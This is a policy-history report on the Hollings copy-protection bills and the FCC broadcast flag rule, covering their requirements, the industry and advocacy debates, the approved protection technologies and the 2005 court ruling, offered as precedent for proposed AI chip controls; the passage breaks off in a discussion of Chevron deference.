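# The Hollings copy-protection bills and the FCC broadcast flag as precedents for AI chip controls

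## What the Hollings bills required and why they failed

### Background

The Hollings bills were two United States Senate proposals to require copy protection in digital equipment. Their sponsor, Ernest "Fritz" Hollings of South Carolina, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. The first, the Security Systems Standards and Certification Act (SSSCA), was a staff draft of August 2001 that Hollings never introduced under that name. He introduced its successor, the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act (CBDTPA), on 21 March 2002. Congress passed neither. Current proposals to require controls in AI chips, such as a check on an exported chip's location, would put a similar duty on manufacturers, so the failure of the two bills is a relevant precedent.

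From 1999, a free service called Napster made it easy to swap music online. Lawsuits crippled it, but successors such as Morpheus and Kazaa had no central server to shut down, and they carried films and television too. More than 11 million Americans were swapping files, according to a *Time* article in the record of a February 2002 Senate Commerce Committee hearing, *Protecting Content in a Digital Age* (2006). Television was also due to move from analog to digital signals. The government had given stations spectrum worth an estimated $70 billion for the move, according to TVWeek's *Digital TV in focus* (2002), but viewers were slow to switch.

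Film studios already used digital rights management (DRM), technology that enforces a rights holder's limits on copying or using digital content. They adopted it by contract. Studios encrypted their DVDs, and companies that wanted to make players accepted licence terms. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) made it illegal to circumvent such protection. It left the choice of protection to private firms, as Leahy (2002) stressed in *Testimony of The Honorable Patrick Leahy*. Apart from a rule for analog video recorders, it did not require devices to respond to protection. A hardware-control mandate, by contrast, legally requires makers or sellers to build into a device a function that limits what its owner can do with it or reports on its use.

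### The two texts

The U.S. Senate's *Security Systems Standards and Certification Act* (2001) and *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002) differed in the details but worked the same way. Both gave the industries a year to agree on a security standard. If they agreed, a federal official would turn their standard into a regulation; if they did not, the official would write one. After that, nobody could sell a new device without the technology.

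| | SSSCA draft | CBDTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | "Interactive digital device": hardware or software with the primary purpose of handling digital information | "Digital media device": hardware or software that copies, plays, displays or passes on copyrighted works in digital form |
| Negotiators | Device makers and copyright owners | The same, plus consumer groups |
| Official who acts if talks fail | Secretary of Commerce | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) |
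| Criteria for the standard | Reliable, renewable, resistant to attack, easy to implement, modular, usable on many platforms | The same, plus extensible, upgradable and not cost prohibitive, with software based on open source code |
| Home copying | Copies for later viewing, except from premium channels | Copies for lawful home use, including from premium channels |
| Fair use | No provision | Rules on how owners may restrict works must take it into account |
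| Removing the technology | Illegal | Illegal if done knowingly |

Several of the changes addressed complaints from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2001), a civil liberties group. It had objected that the SSSCA gave the public no part in the talks and made no allowance for fair use, the doctrine that lets people copy parts of works for purposes such as criticism and teaching. It had also pointed out that the draft covered "other protected content" besides copyrighted material, so a publisher could restrict copying of *Hamlet*, which is out of copyright. The CBDTPA dropped that phrase.

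The new safeguards were still narrow. The right to make a home copy covered programmes as they aired on broadcast, cable and satellite channels, but not CDs, DVDs or downloads. The bill therefore did not guarantee that people could copy a purchased CD to play in the car, which was one of EFF's examples.

The penalties were also lopsided. Both bills borrowed the DMCA's penalties, which include a fine of up to $500,000 and up to five years in prison for a first offence that is wilful and for commercial gain. The CBDTPA applied these to anyone who sold a nonconforming device or removed the copy-protection technology from one, while a studio that restricted a work more than the rules allowed risked damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation.

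### Which devices counted

The CBDTPA changed the scope of the SSSCA's definition from digital information in general to copyrighted works. This excluded little, because copyright attaches automatically to almost anything a person writes, records or photographs. The CBDTPA also dropped the primary-purpose test, so a device qualified if it did any one of the listed things, even incidentally.

A personal computer falls under both definitions, as Hollings intended. So does a free operating system such as Linux, because both bills covered software and an operating system routinely copies files. The SSSCA would clearly have covered volunteers who gave such a system away, because it applied to anyone who offered a device to the public. The CBDTPA applied to manufacturers, importers and sellers. A programmer who posts free code sells nothing, but a court could well have treated that programmer as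 a manufacturer who sends a device across state lines. *Forget MP3 players* (McCullagh, 2002) pointed out the coverage of software the day after Hollings introduced the CBDTPA.

It is debatable whether the SSSCA covers digital cameras, because that depends on whether a camera's primary purpose is taking pictures or storing them. The CBDTPA almost certainly covers them, since a camera stores photographs in digital form and shows them on a screen, and each photograph is normally copyrighted as soon as it is taken. The photographer usually owns the copyright.

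The CBDTPA's wording was broad enough to cover digital hearing aids. *Fritz's Hit List #9*, an entry on Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten's blog Freedom to Tinker, observed that these aids receive, process and retransmit audio in digital form. When the sound is a song, the aid makes a digital copyrighted work audible, which is enough to bring it under the bill. Under the SSSCA, a maker could at least have argued that the aid's primary purpose was to help someone hear.

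Felten had opened the series, in *New Feature*, with Big Mouth Billy Bass, a singing toy fish. A reader suggested that the bill could be redrafted to spare such products while still covering what nearly everyone uses for business or entertainment. Felten replied in Freedom to Tinker's *Fritz's Real Hit List* (2002) that nobody had yet offered a definition that did so, and that the bill's supporters should say what they did mean. That was a fair challenge. The FCC could have written a standard that required very little of a hearing aid, but the CBDTPA gave it no power to exempt one. The bill was broad partly because the device that mattered most to the studios was the general-purpose computer, and words that describe what a computer does with a film also describe what many other products do with sound and pictures.

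### Open source code that owners could not alter

The CBDTPA, a U.S. Senate bill, required "to the extent practicable" that any software in the standard be based on open source code. Open source licences let anyone read a program, change it and distribute the changed version. But section 6 of the bill barred everyone from knowingly altering the security technology in a device that had lawfully entered interstate commerce. A Linux user who deleted the copy check and recompiled the system would have broken the law. Read literally, the section also banned users from fixing a bug in the copy check. Only representatives of the device makers, consumer groups and copyright owners could make changes, and they had to notify the FCC.

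The FCC might have reconciled the two provisions by publishing the code for inspection while requiring devices to run only versions with an approved digital signature. That would have met the bill's wording but removed most of what programmers value in open source. Without a lock of this kind, the protection would have depended largely on people obeying the law, because it is not hard to delete a check from code that one can read and recompile. The FCC could also have declared the open source requirement impracticable. Nothing in the bill indicates which solution Hollings had in mind.

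### The timetable

Suppose the President had signed the CBDTPA on 1 April 2002. If the FCC had used all the time that the bill allowed at each step, the dates would have been these:

| Step | If the industries agreed | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| FCC decides whether there is an adequate agreement (12 months) | 1 April 2003 | 1 April 2003 |
| FCC begins to make the rule (30 days) | 1 May 2003 | 1 May 2003 |
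| FCC publishes the final rule (180 days, or one year) | 28 October 2003 | 1 May 2004 |
| Mandate binds (one year) | 28 October 2004 | 1 May 2005 |

The bill also required the FCC to report to Congress after six months on whether the talks needed more time, but did not let the FCC extend the deadline itself. The SSSCA would have let the Secretary of Commerce extend the deadline by up to six months.

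Neither bill covered devices sold before its mandate applied. At the Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Leslie Vadasz, an executive vice president of the chip maker Intel, said that half a billion personal computers were in use and more than 150 million were sold each year. At that rate, makers would have sold over 450 million more before a mandate starting in May 2005 took effect. All of these would have lacked the required technology, and many could have been used for copying for years afterward.

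### The case for a mandate

Hollings told the Senate Commerce Committee on 28 February 2002 that about 80 per cent of Americans could get broadband but only 10 to 12 per cent took it, because there was too little online worth paying for. Studios, he argued, were holding back their best material for fear of theft. The CBDTPA's findings extended this argument to digital television. Cable and satellite companies could encrypt their signals, but broadcast stations sent theirs unencrypted and so stood to lose the best programmes.

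Congress needed a further reason to make protection compulsory, and supporters of a mandate argued that rival firms had deadlocked. Peter Chernin, president of News Corporation, testified that years of talks with 5C, a group of five electronics and computer companies that licensed a protection technology, had stalled. 5C would not add an obligation to protect broadcast television. By Chernin's account, it cited antitrust risk and feared losing potential licensees. Even a successful agreement would have bound only the firms that signed it. Michael Eisner, the chief executive of Disney, wanted a mandate partly to prevent "unfair competition by non-compliant device manufacturers". This was the sponsors' best point, because if customers prefer machines without restrictions, each maker has a reason to leave the restrictions out, whatever it thinks of piracy.

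Hollings and Eisner also had precedents. A 1962 law required television sets to receive UHF channels, a 1992 law required copy controls in digital audio recorders, and the DMCA required them in analog video recorders. Ted Stevens, the Alaska Republican who co-sponsored the bill, added the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes. Each of these mandates applied to one type of product with a fairly fixed function, though, and Vadasz replied that a computer is a general-purpose device.

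At the hearing, Vadasz said that studios could already protect a film well by encrypting it and keeping it encrypted as it moved between devices in the home. Eisner asked whether technology could stop people from copying a film that was already unprotected on the internet, and Vadasz said no. Encryption controls the copies that a studio sells, but does nothing about one that somebody has filmed in a cinema. Blocking that copy would require every computer to inspect what it played and refuse anything marked as protected. Vadasz's written testimony listed such playback controls among the demands that the computer industry had rejected.

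Eisner said that the studios could live with 90 per cent protection. That was a sensible aim for a measure directed at ordinary users, but it was not obviously achievable while so many older devices remained in use.

### The replies

Computer makers objected less to the price of the component, which Eisner put at 80 cents, than to losing control of design. Vadasz told the Senate Commerce Committee that a chip maker spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single processor and competes on how fast it releases the product, so a regulatory review during development would slow it down. He added that the industry was over 20 times the size of the one it was working to protect. His written figures were $600 billion of spending on information technology and $35 billion of economic output from film, which are different measures and give a ratio of only about 17. The disparity was still large,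 which helps explain why the studios met such heavy resistance.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2002) predicted that the legislation would freeze innovation and have no effect on illegal copying. The opposition of firms with a stake in copy protection was more telling. The Software & Information Industry Association had supported the DMCA, but McCullagh (2002) reported in *Software group to Hollings* that the association would not support the CBDTPA. In eWeek, the head of ContentGuard, which developed DRM, disputed that the private sector was at an impasse.

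EFF argued that portable MP3 players and hard-disk video recorders, which had come to market without anyone's permission, would probably still have been waiting for a standard under a rule of "certify first, innovate later." The mandate never took effect, so this is conjecture, but the concern was reasonable because the mandate would have covered products that did not exist when the FCC wrote the standard.

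Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont had more influence than any of these critics because he chaired the Judiciary Committee, which had jurisdiction over copyright. A week before Hollings introduced the CBDTPA, Leahy called the idea of handing the job to a government agency "wrong-headed". He doubted that an agency would choose the best technology or finish any sooner than the industry talks, and warned that a single standard might not suit all copyright owners. He accepted that broadcast television had no protection and that people could redigitise the analog output of a protected film, a weakness known as the analog hole. Like Vadasz, he saw no easy technical solution to file sharing unless the owner had protected the work from the start. He thought Congress might still need to put into law whatever the industries agreed.

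The sponsors' economic premise also looks weak in hindsight. The CBDTPA's findings described secure protection as "a necessary precondition" for high-quality content online. Legal services were already selling protected music and films when Leahy spoke, and broadband spread through American homes in the following years without the mandate.

### How the bill died

The bill went to Hollings's own committee, which included five of its six sponsors, and seems to have gone no further. Every entry under *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* in the Congressional Record's 2002 index dates from 21 March, the day the bill was introduced. In September, Long (2002) noted in *Two Views of Copyright Protection* that the bill had no companion in the House, that Leahy reportedly opposed it and that the Bush administration had voiced concerns. He saw it more as an opening move by the content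 industry than as a measure likely to pass that year. The bill lapsed when the 107th Congress ended.

Those obstacles are on record, but we can only guess which was decisive, and there is some reason to doubt that Hollings ever pressed for a vote. Next TV's *Hollings Calls for Digital Copyright Rules* reports that he had acknowledged the bill was meant to spur private negotiations. By July 2002 he was urging the FCC to protect digital broadcasts under its existing powers, although its chairman had argued that it lacked the necessary authority, which the CBDTPA would have granted.

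The role of public protest is also uncertain. EFF's *Security Systems Standards and Certification Act (SSSCA)* page attributes the postponement of a hearing on the draft, scheduled for 25 October 2001, to public opposition. But EFF had organised some of that opposition, and the date was six weeks after the 11 September attacks, when the Senate had other reasons to postpone hearings.

A January 2003 agreement between music and computer industry groups came too late to have caused the CBDTPA's failure, but it made a successor less likely. On 14 January the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) announced a joint policy with the Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the Computer Systems Policy Project (CSPP). Pinsent Masons' *Music and IT industry groups agree on copyright strategy* reported that the RIAA undertook to oppose legislation requiring built-in copy protection. In return,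 the computer groups would oppose bills to broaden fair use, according to an Associated Press report in LWN's *Music, Tech Groups OK Copyright Plans (AP)*. The film studios did not join the agreement and lost their main ally.

The record companies conceded less in the agreement than the headlines implied. BSA, CSPP and RIAA's *Technology and Record Company Policy Principles* rejected technical measures "dictated by the government", but accepted that government might enforce specifications the affected industries had developed voluntarily. That is close to the first half of the CBDTPA, in which the FCC would have adopted whatever the industries agreed. The record companies gave up the threat that an official would write the standard if the industries failed to agree on one.

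The other event was that John McCain replaced Hollings as chairman of the Commerce Committee after Republicans won the Senate in November 2002. McCain had told the committee's hearing that the studios' concerns were justified, but also that he was apprehensive of proposals that "select technological winners and losers". Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco still joined a new lobbying group against mandates, as The Register's *Tech firms gather to fight Hollings copy controls* reported. Eisner had praised Cisco at the hearing for its cooperation. By then the live proposal was the broadcast flag, a much narrower measure before the FCC that dealt only with over-the-air digital television.

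## The broadcast flag rule and whom it was meant to stop

The broadcast flag is a code in a digital television signal that tells receiving equipment to limit redistribution of the programme. The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection*, known as the Flag Order and adopted on 4 November 2003, required new equipment to obey the flag. Unlike the Hollings bills, it covered only equipment that received digital television broadcasts. The FCC wanted the rule to stop ordinary viewers from spreading programmes over the internet, not to defeat skilled copiers.

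### The working group

The scheme took shape in the Broadcast Protection Discussion Subgroup, where more than 80 representatives of the film, broadcasting, cable, consumer electronics and computer industries held talks from November 2001 to June 2002. According to the FCC, they agreed on how to mark a programme but not on how hard a device should be to tamper with, which other home devices the scheme should reach, or who should approve the technologies that protect a marked programme.

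The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the studios' trade body, then drafted a complete rule with 5C and filed it with the FCC in December 2002. A rule that bound every manufacturer would have removed 5C's earlier worry about losing licensees. *Implications of the Broadcast Flag* (2003), a primer by the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), reports that the FCC's consultation drew over 5,000 comments, mostly from individuals with concerns about the plan. The FCC kept much of the joint draft but rewrote the parts on which the working group had disagreed.

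### What the rule required

The flag is a few bits of data, separate from the picture and sound. Broadcasters could choose whether to insert it. The FCC declined to bar its use on news or public-domain works, and two commissioners dissented on that point. One of them, Jonathan Adelstein, objected that a station could flag even the State of the Union address.

The duty to respond fell on equipment containing a demodulator, the component that turns a received digital television signal into a usable data stream. Such a device had to check for the flag. If it found none, the viewer could do anything with the programme. If it found one, compliance rules limited where the device could send or record the programme. Similar limits applied until the device had checked. A device could send a flagged programme only:

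- to an analog output, without restriction;
- as a modulated television signal that still carried the flag;
- to a digital output with a protection technology that the FCC had approved;
- to another product in which the first device kept sole control over access, for example by encryption;
- from a computer to an unprotected digital monitor output, at reduced resolution.

To make a digital recording, the device had to use an approved method or tie the recording to itself so that no other machine could open it directly.

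A demodulator cannot comply by itself, because compliance depends on the product around it. The FCC therefore let makers and importers sell demodulators separately only to buyers who had promised in writing to sell them only inside compliant products, or to pass them on only to others who had made the same promise. Buyers had to file these commitments with the FCC, which would make them public and treat any breach as a violation of its rules. Equipment made in the United States solely for export was exempt.

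The duties were to start on 1 July 2005, almost 20 months after the vote. The FCC first had to approve some protection technologies, and manufacturers then needed time to design products around them. Devices sold before that date were exempt.

The FCC insisted that the rule "in no way limits or prevents consumers from making copies", and renamed the proceeding from "Copy Protection" to "Content Protection" to make the point. The rule limited redistribution, and viewers could still make any number of copies. But these copies were less useful than the ones people were used to. The FCC admitted that a DVD recorded on a compliant machine would not play on existing players.

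### A flagged programme in a personal computer

Suppose the rule is in force and somebody plugs a new tuner card into a personal computer, then tunes in to a flagged high-definition film.

The card demodulates the signal and finds the flag. It then has to send the film to the viewing software over the computer's expansion bus, the internal connection the card plugs into. Users can access that bus, so the card must not send the compressed film over it unencrypted. It has to use a secure method that prevents another program from simply capturing the stream.

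The viewer can record the film to the hard disk if the system encrypts the file so that only this tuner product can open it. To make a disc for another machine, the viewer needs an FCC-approved recording method for removable media and a player that supports it.

The rule lets the computer send the film through its analog output at full resolution, whatever device is connected.

The rule for digital monitor outputs is stricter. A computer may send at most 350,000 pixels per frame, at 30 frames per second, over an unprotected Digital Visual Interface (DVI) output. A 1920 by 1080 picture has 2,073,600 pixels, so the monitor receives about a sixth of the detail. A 720 by 480 picture, with 345,600 pixels, just fits. The MPAA had proposed this exception so that older computer displays would keep working. A monitor with an approved protection technology can receive the full picture.

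### The attacker the FCC had in mind

Robustness rules set how hard it must be to defeat a device's protection, which depends on who is trying to defeat it. The MPAA and 5C had proposed detailed requirements for how makers should build devices, guard the data paths inside them and respond when new circumstances made an existing product insecure. The FCC described this as an "expert" level of robustness. The IT Coalition (the computer industry groups BSA and CSPP) suggested that makers should instead assume the attackers would be ordinary users.

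The FCC aimed the broadcast flag rule at ordinary users. It required protection that "an ordinary user using generally-available tools or equipment" could not defeat. It defined those tools broadly. They included screwdrivers and soldering irons, but also debuggers, decompilers and devices for rewriting memory chips, as long as they were widely available at a reasonable price.

The standard did not count tools designed specifically to bypass the protection, so a device would still have met it even if an expert wrote a cracking program that anybody could download and run. The DMCA made it illegal to distribute such programs, but one for DVDs was already circulating online.

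The FCC gave two main reasons for its choice. First, the MPAA itself had said that the flag would work because most consumers would not hack their devices, so the scheme did not need a defence against experts. Second, a general standard let manufacturers decide how to meet it. They could exceed it, and studios could complain to the FCC about a product that fell short.

Even this standard was a problem for open source software. GNU Radio, a free program written by volunteers, could already act as a demodulator on an ordinary computer with a fast analog-to-digital converter. EFF's *FNPRM Comments* (2004) pointed out that users of such a program routinely edit and recompile it, so they could also remove the flag check. The CBDTPA's open source clause had the same problem. EFF argued that the rule did not cover GNU Radio, because the FCC had defined a demodulator as a component and dropped the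 word "software" from the MPAA's draft. The FCC had asked for further comment on the question.

### The "speed bump" argument

The FCC and the MPAA both called the flag a "speed bump". Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Studios lose most from mass redistribution, not from viewers who make copies for themselves.
2. Most viewers will not tamper with a device to get around a restriction.
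3. A viewer who does tamper with a device defeats the protection on that device only.
4. Studios will therefore go on supplying their best programmes to broadcasters, even if a few copies escape.

The FCC used the DVD as its evidence. Hackers had broken the DVD's encryption and anyone could find the software to remove it, yet studios kept releasing films on disc. In 2002 they earned a record $11.6 billion from DVD sales and rentals, compared with $9.3 billion at the American box office. The FCC concluded that the encryption was still an adequate speed bump for most consumers.

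The DVD figures are good evidence that studios will tolerate imperfect protection, but weaker evidence that the protection kept copying down, because films were also slow to download. CDT estimated that a 90-minute DVD film was about 3 gigabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for a typical song. An hour of high-definition television was about 8.5 gigabytes and would have taken around 14 hours to download over a home broadband connection. One commenter told the FCC that uploading it could take four days. The FCC accepted that slow transfers would limit redistribution for the time being, but it expected connections to improve and wanted to act before more unprotected receivers reached homes.

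The claim that tampering affects only one device is the weakest part of the argument. The MPAA said a person who hacked a device would have "no other impact". Hacking one device does leave other devices unaffected, but the programme can then spread from it to anyone with an internet connection.

### How programmes could still escape

A programme could leave a compliant device through the analog hole. A viewer with the tuner card in the example could feed its full-resolution analog signal into a second machine and digitise it again, without breaking into anything. The FCC replied that cable and satellite television had the same weakness and that an industry group was working on it, but acknowledged that no solution was imminent. The reply was accurate but didn't help the flag, because a leak from broadcast, cable or satellite would be enough to defeat it.

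Devices sold before the mandate would have ignored the flag. Manufacturers had made about 700,000 digital receivers by the end of June 2003, according to an industry figure that CDT cited, and perhaps fewer than half were being used to receive broadcasts. The FCC thought this number was small enough for studios to accept, but warned that it would grow. Its timetable allowed sales of noncompliant receivers until July 2005, though Thomson planned to include the technology a year early and two other makers said they might.

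Hobbyists could also build their own receivers. Stations still broadcast the programme unencrypted, so a home-built receiver could ignore the flag without breaking any protection. The rule restricted sale and distribution, so building a receiver for personal use would not have violated it.

None of this would matter much if each leak stayed small. But one leaked file can be copied without limit, and the risk of at least one leak rises quickly with the number of recordings. If N people record a programme and each recording has an independent chance p of reaching the internet, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 10,000 recordings, the results are as follows:

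| Chance that a given recording leaks | Expected number of leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 10% |

The percentages in the first column are illustrative, since nobody had measured them. If the flag deterred nine out of ten people who would otherwise have leaked a recording, the chance of a leak would fall only from near certainty to 63 per cent. If it deterred 99 out of 100, the chance would fall to 10 per cent, but for a programme with a million recordings it would still be 99.995 per cent. The flag would therefore have worked best for programmes that few people recorded, but the FCC was mainly concerned about "high value" programmes, which many people would record.

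The flag also would not have slowed anyone who wanted the leaked copy. A downloaded file does not pass through a demodulator, so the rule would not have required the recipient's computer to check it. Vadasz had described the same problem to the Senate Commerce Committee.

CDT thought that a speed bump was a realistic goal, but that stopping every perfect copy was not. It concluded that the flag would probably make widespread redistribution harder for the average consumer. That seems right for consumers who wanted to upload programmes, but doubtful for the much larger number who would only download them.

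### Why the FCC rejected encryption at the source

Some companies, including Motorola, wanted stations to encrypt their broadcasts, as cable and satellite companies did. Encryption would have been stronger than the flag, because a receiver can ignore the flag and still show the programme, but it can't show an encrypted broadcast without the key. Encryption would have blocked most home-built receivers, although the analog hole would have remained.

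The FCC objected to the cost and delay of encryption, though it did not dispute its security. Owners of existing receivers would have had to buy new equipment to keep using them. Developing and approving a standard was estimated to take several years, during which shops would have kept selling receivers that could not decrypt the signal. The FCC also saw no evidence that the added security was worth what consumers would pay for it.

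The cost of converters was not obviously prohibitive. CDT thought that a converter would probably cost around $100, or about $70 million in total for all the receivers made by mid-2003. Delay was a stronger objection than cost, because receiver sales were growing. CDT also reported that many people considered encryption politically unworkable, given the American tradition of free broadcast television.

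The FCC treated the same receivers as few enough that it could accept leaks from them, but too numerous to make obsolete. Those positions are consistent if the aim is to slow down ordinary users, but much harder to reconcile if a single leak is enough to defeat the scheme.

### Who approved the protection technologies

The compliance rules sent most digital copies through approved technologies, so whoever controlled the approvals would have had great influence over the design of televisions, recorders and computers. The MPAA and 5C proposed that a technology should qualify in any of four ways:

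- three major studios or broadcast groups, including at least two studios, used or approved it;
- two major studios used or approved it and ten major device makers had licensed it;
- it was at least as effective as a technology already on the list;
- the licence of an approved technology named it as acceptable.

The MPAA described this as approval by the marketplace. Advocacy groups objected that it put the studios in charge, and manufacturers wanted to certify their own products against objective technical criteria. The FCC agreed with the critics on the main point and refused to give one industry so much control. It noted that even the "at least as effective" test would depend on what the studios had already approved. The FCC postponed choosing a permanent system. In the meantime, it would decide each application itself after a period for objections, considering security, licence terms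 and the effect on consumers.

Thirteen technologies applied in the first round. In the FCC's *Digital Output Protection Technology and Recording Method Certifications* (2004), adopted on 4 August 2004, the commissioners approved them all, subject to conditions. The FCC (2004) published this list the same day, here grouped by function:

| Function | Approved technologies |
|---|---|
| Protecting a programme as it moves between devices | DTCP (5C), HDCP (Digital Content Protection), TiVoGuard (TiVo) |
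| Protecting a recording | CPRM (4C Entity), Vidi (Philips and Hewlett-Packard), D-VHS (JVC), four versions of MagicGate (Sony) |
| Managing digital rights more generally | Windows Media DRM (Microsoft), Helix (RealNetworks), SmartRight (Thomson and partners) |

Two of the approved technologies restricted copying, despite the FCC's assurances. HDCP, which protects the link to a display, allowed no copying, and D-VHS limited how many generations of copies a viewer could make. The FCC accepted them because they predated the Flag Order and because other approved technologies allowed copying. It said that such restrictions would weigh strongly against future applicants.

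The FCC approved thirteen technologies, but this did not guarantee much competition. It expected DTCP to become the main standard because DTCP was the only approved output technology that both permitted copying and was open to other manufacturers under licence. Martin (2004), in *Statement of Commissioner Kevin J. Martin*, worried that a clause in DTCP's licence restricting patent claims could hinder competition and innovation.

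The sharpest dispute was over distance. The MPAA wanted programmes sent over computer networks to stay in and around the home. For DTCP, this meant that data could pass through no more than three routers, and that a message from one device to another had to get a reply within 7 milliseconds. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time limit rules out any device more than about 1,050 kilometres away. Delays in real networks would make the practical range much shorter. The FCC considered the router limit inadequate by itself, because a virtual private network can hide the routers along the way. Microsoft and RealNetworks adopted both limits.

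TiVo refused to adopt such a check. Its system, TiVoGuard, let a customer send recordings over the internet, but normally only among ten devices registered to the same account. The MPAA objected that this did not prevent "unauthorized" redistribution. The FCC answered that its goal was to prevent "indiscriminate" redistribution, and approved TiVoGuard without a distance limit. The studios had some basis for their reading, since the Federal Register version of the FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) used "unauthorized" in its summary. But the FCC's answer fit the rest of the Flag Order better, because a customer who watches a recording at a second home is not distributing it to the public. The studios petitioned the FCC over the approvals of TiVoGuard and SmartRight, and CDT (2004) filed a response supporting the narrower standard.

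## The court ruling against the broadcast flag and its aftermath

The broadcast flag rule never took effect. On 6 May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers would have had to comply, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck it down in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. Judge Harry Edwards's opinion held that Congress had not given the FCC the power to make such a rule. The court did not rule on whether the flag was good policy, so Congress could still have authorised it.

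### How a library got the case into court

Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers challenged the Flag Order. A federal court can hear a case only if the challenger has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. An association can rely on an injury to one of its members. The MPAA, which had joined the case on the FCC's side, contested the organisations' standing, although the FCC did not.

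The court asked for more evidence, and the challengers filed 13 sworn statements. The court needed only one, from Peggy Hoon, a librarian at North Carolina State University. She explained that the university's libraries helped a professor put short, password-protected clips of a Univision programme online for a distance-learning Spanish course. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, and the court found a substantial probability that the flag would prevent it.

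The MPAA replied that manufacturers might eventually win approval for devices that allowed such uses, so any injury would come from the manufacturers' decisions and not from the FCC. The court called this argument "specious", because without the rule the libraries could carry on as before. The example was also awkward for the FCC on policy grounds, since the FCC said it wanted to stop only "indiscriminate" redistribution, and a page open to one Spanish class is hardly that.

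### The argument from delegated authority

Delegated authority is the power that Congress gives an agency by statute. Congress grants some powers expressly, such as the FCC's power to prevent interference between stations. The FCC also has ancillary jurisdiction, an implied power to regulate matters within its general remit when this helps it carry out duties Congress gave it. A rule made under ancillary jurisdiction must meet two conditions:

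- The general grant of jurisdiction in Title I of the Communications Act of 1934 covers the subject of the rule.
- The rule is reasonably ancillary to the FCC's performance of its statutory duties.

The FCC relied only on its ancillary jurisdiction. Supporters of the flag had also cited a 1996 provision on digital television licences, but opponents argued that it covered stations, not equipment makers.

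The court's argument has five steps:

1. An agency has only the power that Congress gives it.
2. The FCC's general grant covers communication by wire or radio. It covers receiving equipment only while that equipment takes part in a transmission.
3. The flag does not affect the transmission. It limits what a device can do with a programme after the transmission is complete.
4. The Flag Order therefore fails the first condition for ancillary jurisdiction.
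5. The FCC named no other source of power, so it had no authority to adopt the rule.

The FCC disputed step 2. The Communications Act defines radio communication as the transmission of signs, pictures and sounds, including all "apparatus" and services "incidental to such transmission", such as the "receipt" of communications. In the Flag Order, the FCC concluded that a television receiver is apparatus for receipt, and so part of the circuit of messages sent and received. On that reading, the FCC's general grant of jurisdiction covered receivers at all times.

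The court answered that the FCC had ignored the words "incidental to such transmission". The definition covers apparatus because of its part in a transmission, not because someone could use it for one. Otherwise the first condition would exclude almost nothing. The court added that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", a Supreme Court phrase meaning that it does not grant sweeping powers through minor wording. The court also noted that the FCC had never claimed this power in 70 years and had previously told Congress that it had no such power.

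Step 3 holds only if transmission of each part of the signal ends when that part reaches the receiver, because a compliant device would have checked for the flag and restricted its outputs while the programme was still being broadcast. That reading is defensible, since the flag controlled only what a device did with data it had already received.

Earlier cases supported the same conclusion but did not settle the matter. In 1968 the Supreme Court let the FCC regulate cable television, which no statute had yet put under its control. In 1972 the Court narrowly upheld a rule that required larger cable systems to carry programmes of their own, but in 1979 it struck down a rule that made them open channels to outsiders. Cable systems plainly carried communication by wire, so those cases mainly concerned the second condition. Edwards reasoned that if the Supreme Court had been cautious even about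 the second condition, his court should be at least as cautious about the first.

A closer parallel came from Chicago, where a citizens' group complained that the planned Sears Tower would cause ghost images on television sets. The FCC said it had no jurisdiction over the building, and a federal appeals court agreed, since affecting communications was not enough to bring something under the FCC's control.

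The court did not decide the challengers' arguments that the flag conflicted with copyright law and that the FCC's reasoning was inadequate. It struck down only the requirement that manufacturers build equipment that obeyed the flag, so stations could still transmit it and manufacturers could choose to obey it.

The FCC had reason to expect this outcome. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy voted for the Flag Order but voiced doubts about the agency's jurisdiction, and she hoped that any court review would come before the rule took effect.

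### Mandates that Congress did authorise

If the ruling had meant that the government could not regulate the design of receivers at all, it would have cast doubt on several older laws. It did not, because Congress had authorised those mandates by statute:

| Law | What the device must do | Who sets the details |
|---|---|---|
| All Channel Receiver Act, 1962 | Television sets must adequately receive every broadcast channel | FCC |
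| Television Decoder Circuitry Act, 1990 | Sets with screens of 13 inches or more must be able to display closed captions | FCC |
| Telecommunications Act, 1996 | Sets of the same size must let viewers block programmes by rating (the V-chip) | FCC |
| DMCA, 1998 | Analog video recorders must respond to a specified copy-control technology | Congress, in the statute itself |

Of these, the V-chip works most like the flag. Both rely on a code in the broadcast to restrict what a set does with a programme it has already received. The FCC would probably have met the same objection if it had required the V-chip under ancillary jurisdiction. The main practical difference is that the viewer decides whether to use the V-chip.

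The DMCA's duty is closest to the flag in purpose. Congress imposed it directly on manufacturers and sellers, so nobody could argue that an agency had exceeded its powers. Congress also barred copyright owners from using it to stop people from recording ordinary free broadcasts.

Even when a statute names a device, it can limit what an agency may require of that device. The first version of the 1962 bill would have let the FCC set "minimum performance standards" for all television sets. After complaints that this was too broad, Congress let the FCC require only that sets be "capable of adequately receiving" all channels. The FCC later set a standard for UHF reception that existing technology could not meet, and the Washington appeals court vacated it in 1980. But in 2003 the same court upheld an FCC rule, issued under the same act, that required digital tuners, because a set without one could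 not receive digital channels at all.

The court also used the 1962 act as evidence against the flag, reasoning that Congress would have had little reason to grant the FCC a limited power over receivers if it already had a general one. It drew the same inference from a 1982 act that let the FCC require home electronics to withstand radio interference. The FCC argued that such statutes limited its powers only on the subjects they covered, and that the 1982 act was meant to keep states from making their own rules. The inference is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt. But the court had already reached its result from the 1934 act and treated the two later acts only as confirmation.

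### Why the ruling did not depend on deference

The FCC had asked for deference under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read the statute differently. If the statute was clear, courts applied it as Congress wrote it.

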